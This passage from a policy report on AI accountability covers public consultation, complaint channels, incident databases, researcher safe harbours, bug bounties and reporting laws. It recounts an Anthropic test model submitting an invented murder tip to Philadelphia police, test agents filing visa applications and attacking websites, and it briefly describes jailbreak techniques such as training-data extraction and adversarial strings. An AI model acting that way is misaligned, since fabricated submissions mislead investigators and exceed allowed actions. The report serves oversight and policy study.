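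People harmed by AI have similar problems. They often cannot tell whether the fault lies with the developer, with the business that built a product on its model, or with a known limit of the technology. Customers can at least cancel their subscriptions, but people who have never used a model have no such option when criminals use it to rob their bank, no matter how many test results the developer publishes.

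### A certificate in Karachi and a contract in Bangladesh

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. Two inspectors had found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*).

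According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a federal investigation after the fire found that the factory had no fire alarms. It also found that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, grilles covered the windows, and the owners had illegally added a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

Four organisations were involved in issuing the certificate. Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, had written the standard, and a related American body accredited the firms that certified factories. One of these firms, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate without visiting the factory. It had subcontracted the audit to a local firm that the accreditation body had not approved. After the fire, RINA blamed the government for not following up inspections, while Social Accountability International and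 the accreditation body said that RINA was solely responsible.

Workers had no safe way to correct the auditors. Survivors recalled having to lie about their working conditions or face dismissal. Fear of reprisals often keeps people silent, and it can be well founded. Fox cites Indian media reports of at least 50 murders of people who had requested information under the country's right-to-information law.

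RINA (2018) maintained that the factory complied when the auditors visited and that conditions changed in the following two months. That may be true of the exits, which a manager can unlock for an inspection and then lock again. It is less likely to be true of the mezzanine, which the owners would have had to build in those two months. Outsiders cannot check RINA's account against the audit report, because RINA said it could not release the report for legal reasons.

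The cause of the fire is also unsettled. A Pakistani court ruled it arson, but in June 2026 the country's Supreme Court acquitted the two men sentenced to death for it, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). Arson would not justify the certificate, because working exits and alarms protect people however a fire starts.

Survivors and labour groups complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that mediates disputes under international guidelines for companies. The office recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without accepting liability (Italy National Contact Point, 2020). It could not publish the conciliator's report because RINA did not agree. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA had also refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have paid the families. KiK,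 the German retailer that bought most of the factory's clothes, paid $1 million in emergency relief and agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million more.

In April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) records that more than 40 clothing companies, two global unions and four Bangladeshi union federations signed the Accord in response that May. It created a different kind of oversight, in which the companies accepted independent inspections and promised that factories would have deadlines and financial support for repairs.

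The Accord was a binding contract, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. They did so twice, and one brand settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Brands also had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, so factory owners risked losing their largest customers.

| | SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Confidential audit report | Inspection reports and repair plans published for each factory |
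| Voice | Workers answered auditors under threat of dismissal | Unions helped to govern the programme; workers joined factory safety committees |
| Duty to answer | None owed to workers | Factories had to submit and carry out repair plans by set dates |
| Consequences | Possible loss of the certificate | Loss of orders for factories; arbitration for brands |

The first inspections covered 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety issues, with hazards in every factory (The World, *More than 80,000 safety issues identified at Bangladesh factories*, 2014). Inspectors have since returned many times. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which now runs the inspections, reports that by 30 June 2026 inspectors had recorded 156,325 problems at the 1,773 factories then covered and had verified that 81% were corrected.

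Thirteen years after the Accord began, about 30,000 problems still had no verified repair. Inspectors found 39% of all problems after their initial inspections, so a certificate based on a single visit would have missed them. About 12,632 workers now serve on factory safety committees in Bangladesh, according to IndustriALL (2026), a global union federation that signed the Accord.

These figures come from organisations that run or support the programme, and they measure repairs rather than lives saved. No trial has compared similar factories with and without the Accord. But fire doors and alarms in thousands of buildings are real improvements, and inspectors checked them individually.

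Factory owners also challenged the Accord in court, and some brands left it, according to IndustriALL. In 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners have seats alongside brands and unions, took over the Accord's operations in Bangladesh. The council cannot legally make brands stop buying from factories that fall behind on repairs, The Daily Star reported. Brands' obligation to do so now comes from a separate international agreement, whose Bangladesh programme covered 248 brands and retailers in September 2026, according to the International Accord (2026).

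The Accord worked because the brands had power over factories and the unions had a contract with the brands. Large business customers and cloud providers have some of the same power over AI developers. But people exposed to risks from AI have no organization like a union that could negotiate and sign a contract for them.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have mostly consulted people without giving them enforceable rights. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution" for a chatbot, to test whether the public could do so. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, which is a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

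A survey company recruited participants to reflect the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across different groups of opinion, and rewrote them as principles.

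About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The company then trained one research model on each set of principles. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, so public input did not make the model noticeably less capable. The model trained on the public's principles also showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Participants could influence the rules for a research model, but Anthropic had chosen the question and kept the right to decide what to do with the answers, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

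In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams designing democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and OpenAI picked the winners. It said at the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for now. In January 2024, it announced a team to build on the winners' ideas.

OpenAI's next large exercise, in August 2025, was a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. They ranked possible answers to difficult requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, it changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. OpenAI answered participants by publishing its reasons, but it had no duty to do so.

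Both companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company's safety claims were true, how much catastrophic risk participants would accept, or whether to release a particular model. Even if a company followed every suggestion, participants could not hold it to the promises in its safety framework.

Meta's Oversight Board has more power over a narrower subject. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to review its decisions about posts, and it took its first cases in 2020. The company chose four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members, mainly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board, which gives members some protection if they displease the company.

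Meta must carry out its Oversight Board's decision about a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It has to respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them. In 2021 users submitted more than a million appeals. The board published 20 decisions that year and overruled Meta in 14 of them.

The board depends on Meta for information. In October 2021, it said Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The board had asked about the system, but the system's scale became public only when journalists obtained internal documents.

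Meta can also change its rules without consulting the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. The board has influenced how Meta labels AI-generated images and video, but it was not set up to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

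| | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's public input | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 US adults | Ten grant-winning teams; later more than 1,000 survey participants | Mainly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians |
| Who chose them | A survey company, to match the population | OpenAI | Meta and the first co-chairs |
| What they could decide | Nothing final; they proposed and voted on principles | Nothing final; they suggested methods and ranked answers | Whether particular posts stayed up |
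| Was the company bound? | No | No | Yes on particular posts, no on policy |
| Later effect | One principle added to Claude 3's constitution | Some changes to the Model Spec | Many individual reversals; Meta changed major policies alone in 2025 |

### Taking the companies to court

People can also try to impose consequences that a company has not agreed to. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

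Unlike public consultation, a lawsuit requires the companies to respond to the plaintiffs' claims. If the companies fail to get the case dismissed early, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Even if the case settles, the public could learn things that system cards leave out.

Private plaintiffs will have trouble establishing standing under California's main unfair-competition law. Since 2004, they have had to show a loss of money or property, which most people who fear a future catastrophe have not suffered. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time to respond to a harmful practice, which may help non-profits. A judge may still be reluctant to halt an industry that California's legislature chose to regulate through SB 53.

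The suit could also discourage candour. If a company's admission that its technology is dangerous becomes evidence for shutting down its research, its lawyers will probably advise executives to say less about the risks.

Public Citizen and the other groups speak for the public only in a loose sense, since the public did not elect them. A court can at least hear the companies' side, and anyone who disagrees with the plaintiffs can ask to file an opposing brief.

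### Can lay people judge technical risks?

Few members of the public could tell whether a biology test was hard enough or whether a model deliberately did badly on it. These are questions of fact, and it makes sense to leave them to independent experts.

How much risk to accept is a question of values, and everyone who bears the risk has a claim to a say in it. Suppose experts agree that releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. Even if these invented figures were real and exact, expertise in biology or machine learning would not qualify anyone to decide whether the model's benefits justified that toll, or whether people who never use the model should have to bear the risk.

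In practice, technical questions and value judgements overlap. Experts make a value judgement when they decide which harms to test for, or how much evidence they need before they call a model safe. If they stop testing after a week because nothing has gone wrong, they have accepted some chance of error on everyone else's behalf. A public panel could set the acceptable chance of error in advance and leave the experts to work out how much testing that requires.

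The public also needs facts to make value judgments. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most did not know their other options, and they might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A panel on AI would likewise need to know about options such as delaying a release or limiting it to vetted users. It would also need advisers the company did not choose, since participants who rely on the company's explanation may repeat its conclusions.

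There is some evidence that ordinary people can do this work. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 citizens selected to reflect the population spent several weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion. In 2017 most of them recommended a much more liberal law, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. Abortion is more familiar to most people than AI, and the facts were better established, so a panel on frontier models would have a harder task.

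Affected people may also know things that experts do not. An engineer can best calculate whether a column will support a factory floor, but the workers are more likely to know that a supervisor locks the fire exit once the inspectors leave.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

A thousand Americans cannot represent everyone a model might affect, many of whom live in other countries. Even in a perfect national sample of 1,000 adults, a group that makes up 1% of the adult population will have only about ten members, and the other 990 people can outvote them on a risk that falls mainly on that group. Anthropic's organisers reduced this problem by looking for agreement across opinion groups, but a small minority may not form a group that the software can detect.

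Organisers can recruit more people from groups at greater risk, or invite those groups to choose their own representatives. Randomly selected people are less likely than chosen representatives to have a political agenda, but nobody can vote them out if they do a poor job. Fox therefore distinguishes between collecting many people's opinions and representing them, which includes negotiating on their behalf. The unions in the Bangladesh Accord could negotiate for workers because they had members and a continuing organisation, though they did not represent every garment worker.

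Letting the authorities pick the representatives is usually worse. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, local officials chose three parents for each village's education committee. Researchers found that a quarter of the parents listed as members denied belonging to the committee, and 92% of villagers had never heard of it.

These limits are a reason to be modest about what a panel's approval means, but not to leave the decision to AI companies, whose executives represent the affected public even less well. A survey of American adults can show what American adults think, but it cannot substitute for the consent of people in Kenya or India who will use the same model.

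### When consultation is publicity

A company can advertise that it consulted the public even if the consultation changed nothing. Arnstein found that officials measured participation by how many people came to meetings, took home brochures or answered questionnaires. AI companies can similarly publish the number of participants, countries and votes, but these figures are weak evidence that the participants had any influence. Consultation may even do harm if it persuades legislators that the public already has a say.

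Companies can reply that consultation is useful even when it isn't binding. Denver's planners changed their programme although they had no obligation to. A developer might also learn more from an open discussion than from a formal process in which its lawyers vet every answer. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec show that comments can affect a company's rules.

The difference would be easier to see if a company committed itself beforehand. It could say which decision was open to change, promise to publish the participants' conclusions in their own words, and set a date for explaining why it rejected any of them. For decisions about serious risk, it could also let an outside body enforce the result, as the brands did in Bangladesh.

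A simple test is whether participants can bring about a result the company does not want. Meta's Oversight Board can do this for individual posts and has done so repeatedly, but the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted could not.

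## How can people outside a company report harm from its AI?

People need a way to report an AI product that has hurt them, or a fault that could hurt others, in addition to consultations on what a company should do in future. Customers, researchers and other members of the public have different ways to report these problems, but none of them is guaranteed a response.

### A user, a bystander and a researcher

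A man who ends up in hospital after he stops taking a heart drug on a chatbot's advice would probably write to the company first. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, lists an email address where users can report safety problems. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires every frontier developer, when it releases a new model, to publish a way for people to contact it, but doesn't require the developer to reply.

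The man could also complain to the FTC, which uses complaints to look for patterns but does not settle individual cases. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal where the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents" (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). His case almost certainly would not qualify, because the definition is aimed at catastrophes and at models that escape control. Even if it did, the office might not review his report, since it must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. To get compensation, he would have to sue and prove that the advice caused his illness.

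A bystander has less information to report. A woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself online may never have used an image generator, and she probably cannot tell which one made them. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required social networks and similar sites to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. An ordinary person's report rarely sets a legal deadline like this, though only the FTC can enforce it. The deadline applies to the site that hosts the picture, not to the developer of the model that produced it.

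A researcher usually knows which model is at fault and can prove it. But to show that a model will explain how to make a poison, the researcher has to ask it to, and the company's terms of service probably forbid that. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Laws against retaliation mostly protect workers, so they are little help to a customer or an academic.

### The European Union's two complaint channels

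Under the European Union's *Article 85, EU AI Act* (2024), any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the authority responsible for the product, which is sometimes the European AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a hospital buys a chatbot from a company that built it on someone else's model, a complaint about the chatbot goes to a national authority.

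Complainants use the Office's online form to describe the breach in detail and say which country it happened in. They must give their names and contact details. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* promises them confidentiality, a reference number, and a message if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account. It gives complainants no right to an investigation or to compensation, though they can still go to court.

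A complaint must also identify a broken rule. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules for stand-alone systems to December 2027, so a job applicant can't yet complain that the maker of a hiring tool broke them.

The form has a larger gap for frontier models, because it excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties of model developers. Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, reduce their dangers and report serious incidents. A member of the public who believes that OpenAI underestimated the risks of Astra therefore cannot use the form to complain.

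A separate channel for those complaints is open only to "downstream providers", meaning firms that build AI systems on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks such a firm to email a signed form, explain why it qualifies, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. This channel is not anonymous either. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission keeps personal data from a case for ten years after closing it, and that the company under complaint can see the file to defend itself. A start-up's supplier could therefore learn that it had complained, so a start-up with no alternative supplier may well stay quiet.

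The Office accepts anonymous reports through a third tool, but only from people with a professional connection to an AI provider. An independent researcher could instead take evidence about a frontier model to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts who advise the Office and can send it formal alerts about large-scale risks. The researcher would still have to persuade the panel to act.

| Where the report goes | Who can use it | What the recipient must do | Protection for the reporter |
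|---|---|---|---|
| Company's contact address | Anyone | Usually nothing | Usually none |
| California's incident portal | Anyone | Review developers' reports; reviewing the public's is optional | Reports exempt from public-records requests |
| EU complaints tool | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Take the complaint into account | Confidential, not anonymous |
| EU channel for downstream providers | Firms building on another company's model | Examine the complaint | Confidential, but the accused company can see the file |

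### What incident databases count

People can also send a report to a public database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020 and is now run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. It collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit one, usually with a link to a news article. Editors check the submission, record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, and group articles about the same event under one number. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news from around the world. Companies don't have to reply to entries in either one.

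These databases help identify what kinds of harm occur, and Brundage and colleagues used 300 entries this way to test their four categories of risk. They cannot show how often harm occurs, because the number of entries depends on how many events reach the press. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harmful events in one year and 1% of them enter a database, adding 100 entries. The next year there are only 8,000 events, but journalists have become more interested in AI and 2% get in. The database gains 160 entries that year, 60% more than the year before, although the number of harmful events fell by 20%.

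Even a complete list of incidents would have to be compared with how much people use AI, since twice as many incidents among four times as many users would be an improvement. Counting entries is also a poor way to measure harm, because one entry might record a single embarrassing answer and another a faulty system that wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits. And the press rarely hears about harms that victims never connect with AI.

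### Flaw reports and safe harbours

People outside a company can find many of its AI's faults before those faults hurt anyone. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Software companies and security researchers have long handled flaws this way, but nobody had set out an equivalent process for AI.

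*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, argued that researchers who find flaws in AI systems often keep quiet, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The 34 authors came from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy, according to Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers.

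The first proposal is a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and its version, describe what happened and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the behaviour violates. If the flaw has hurt somebody, the report would also describe the harm. A common form would make it easier for companies to sort reports and for researchers to send the same report to several companies.

AI flaws can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, a company that tries the question 20 times has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem. A useful report therefore has to include how many times the researcher tried and how often the flaw appeared.

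The second proposal is that companies should accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. An earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), distinguished two kinds of protection. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. If it adds a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. Researchers need both because a company can end their work without taking legal action, simply by closing their accounts.

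One objection is that a criminal caught asking for a poison recipe would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and co-authors want researchers to follow rules of engagement to qualify for protection. The 2024 paper suggested that companies let outside bodies decide who gets research access, so that a university, for example, could vouch for its own staff. That would stop many impostors, but it could also shut out capable amateurs, who find a good share of ordinary software flaws.

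The third proposal is a central body that would pass flaw reports to every affected company. In July 2023, researchers showed that strings of odd characters they had developed using freely downloadable models could also get past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. A researcher who told only one company about such a trick would leave the others exposed, and the first company might have little reason to warn its rivals. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this job for software since 1988. An AI version would have to guard its files closely, because an unrepaired flaw shared by several models is valuable to attackers.

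### Which companies protect researchers now?

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators in February 2025. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, announced standard terms it had written for AI companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026).

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report a good-faith researcher, even one who bypassed technical barriers. It waives conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will, if asked, help make it known that the research was done in good faith. The statement covers only the company's own systems and research reported to it while its programme is active. It may not cover people who withhold findings until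 they are paid, do unnecessary damage, or copy a model to build a competitor. It contains no explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that companies can choose to adopt the framework and advertise this with a banner on their HackerOne profile. In May 2026, the profile of a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) had closed showed HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, but the entry for the AI version was blank. This is weak evidence about the replacement programme.

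According to the Knight Institute's version of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, most AI companies in 2024 gave legal protection to researchers who looked for security problems such as account break-ins, but not to those who studied bias or dangerous answers. The paper named Cohere and OpenAI as exceptions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could not be sure they were protected until after they had done the work.

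Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, show which problems companies are willing to hear about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies' programmes as of June.

| Company | What it pays for | Top reward | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways round its filters on harmful biology questions; security flaws | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
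| OpenAI (two-month GPT-5.5 programme) | Ways round its safeguards on biology | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement covering all findings |
| Google | Listed AI flaws and abuse, including "rogue actions" by a model | $20,000 | Researcher chooses the date but should give notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | $30,000 | Company gets reasonable time to investigate first |
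| xAI | Conventional security flaws; model behaviour excluded | $20,000 | Confidential until xAI closes the report |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public programme found | | |

The two programmes with non-disclosure agreements concentrate on weapons advice, the most dangerous subject, and there is a good case for keeping a working method of extracting it secret. But a permanent agreement also prevents researchers from telling the public that a company's safeguards failed, even after the company has repaired them. A company can run a bounty and still let researchers decide when to publish, as Google does. A researcher who finds that Grok, xAI's chatbot, encourages self-harm can't claim a bounty from xAI.

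### What companies must report themselves

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face the same maximum penalty as those that break their own safety frameworks, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

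The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one of the ways the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon
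- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm, with 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death. The EU's list of reportable harms is wider than the states' lists, since it includes serious harm to one person's health, rights or property.

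California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them every year, starting in 2027.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site and had a form for tips about unsolved murders. The model filled it in with an invented sighting of somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

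The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the department did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

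SB 53 would not have shortened the delay. Nobody died or was hurt, and the model misled the police, not its developer, so the tip does not fit any of the law's four definitions. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model and may fall below the law's computing threshold, in which case reporting is "encouraged, but not required". Even if the law had applied in full, its 15-day limit would have started on 28 September, when Anthropic found the tip, so a report on 7 October would have been on time. Under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, that report would have been six days late, but the other 72 days would still not have counted.

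A disclosure deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem gives it no reason to look for one. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It deserves credit for looking, since a less careful company would have found nothing to disclose. Requiring companies to check their logs promptly whenever a test touches the live internet would do more to fix this than a shorter deadline.

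None of the outside channels would have helped either. The police did not know that an AI model had written to them, so they could not complain to Anthropic or to a regulator, and no journalist could have added the case to a database. When victims cannot see the damage, only the developer can report it, and SB 53 requires the developer to tell a state office but not the victim.

On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House announced that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The announcement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump formed after the September accord, which he called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation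 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The requirement addresses the right problem, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the reporting on it specified no way of monitoring compliance and no penalty. The same article describes 20 visa applications that an Anthropic test model submitted to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August.

In its defence, Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems true of the tip. Minor cases are still worth reporting because the next form might reach a detective.

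### How aviation collects mistakes

American aviation has a system for learning from minor cases. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

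The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. The programme is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have sent it more than two million reports.

Expert analysts at NASA read each report, call the reporter if something is unclear, and remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They alert the FAA, or whoever else can fix the problem, to urgent hazards and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter. NASA cannot order repairs. It warns database users that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs, for the same reasons that apply to AI incidents.

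Reporters get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

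Sending reports to a body separate from the enforcer would also work well for AI. California already separates the two roles, since the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General sues. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's rule against using reports to punish the people who send them, so a developer's lawyers will treat a borderline report as a possible admission of wrongdoing and advise against filing it. An independent body with technical staff could collect reports of near misses, while serious incidents would still go to the enforcer.

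Aviation's immunity for people who report problems is harder to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA controls their licences. AI engineers don't need licences and are more likely to fear their employer, so a regulator's promise not to fine them would be little comfort. For outside researchers, the equivalent is a safe harbour, which only the company can give unless lawmakers impose one. Giving the company itself immunity might encourage it to report small mistakes, but a developer could also use a quick report to escape the penalty for a careless release. Aviation's limits on immunity would help reduce that risk, particularly the exclusion of accidents and deliberate violations.

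Confidential reporting suits people who want to pass on a warning, but the man in hospital wants compensation and has to identify himself to get it. People who report aviation incidents also tend to know what went wrong, because they were flying the aircraft or guiding it, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the answer and the company has the logs. An AI reporting system modelled on aviation's would therefore help researchers and engineers most, and injured users would still need regulators and courts.

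Publishing lessons from reports would be the body's most valuable function and perhaps its most difficult. A pilot who reads about a confusing approach chart can avoid the same mistake, and few readers could use the story to cause a crash. But a detailed account of how somebody got round a model's safeguards shows readers how to do it themselves. The body would have to delay some lessons until companies had repaired the flaw, and never publish others in full. California's yearly summary discloses too little, since a developer can't learn much from an anonymised total months after the event.

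### False, duplicate and malicious reports

A reporting channel open to everyone will receive many worthless reports. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, 200 of them serious, and a screening tool flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the rest. Staff would receive 180 serious reports and 490 others, so only 27% of the flagged reports would be serious, and 20 serious reports would go unread. Checking a random sample of the rejected reports would at least let staff estimate how many serious ones the tool misses.

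AI has made the problem of worthless reports worse, because anyone can now produce a convincing flaw report in seconds. The volunteers behind curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying bug bounties in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real flaw. Ending the payments removes one motive for sending bad reports, but also a reason for skilled people to look for flaws.

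Duplicate reports are easier to handle and more useful. If fifty users report the same dangerous answer, that suggests the fault is common, so the company should link the reports and keep a count. It should interpret the count carefully, because one person can send fifty messages and an organised campaign can send thousands.

The accused should have a chance to reply, because some reports may be malicious. A competitor might invent a scandal, or a politician might use a takedown request to remove a genuine photograph. Civil liberties groups criticised the Take It Down Act over this risk of abuse, arguing that a site with 48 hours to decide will remove almost anything. A regulator with more time can ask for the company's logs before acting. Penalties for knowingly false reports are reasonable, as long as people who make honest mistakes need not fear them.

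Requiring names, as the EU's two complaint channels do, would also discourage false reports, but it would discourage some true ones too. The model in Philadelphia left the name and contact fields blank, The Business Times reported. A real witness to a murder who feared the killer might have done the same. The police have not explained why their system marked the tip as spam.

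## Which laws protect AI workers who report a danger or a false safety claim?

Only Anthropic's staff could have found the false police tip, because the evidence was in the company's test records. If managers keep such a discovery quiet, outsiders will hear of it only from an employee. That employee relies on the company for a salary, shares and sometimes the right to live in the country. Whistleblower laws make it safer to speak by forbidding retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.

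*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research that credits whistleblowers with uncovering 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits with 16.5%. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. The figures cover only detected fraud, and a dangerous AI model is also harder to recognise than a forged invoice.

The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, describes a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries, state laws and court rulings. An AI worker's protection therefore depends on their job, what they report, whom they tell and where they work.

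### California's general law

Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. They may report it to a government agency, the police, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law still protects employees who make a reasonable mistake.

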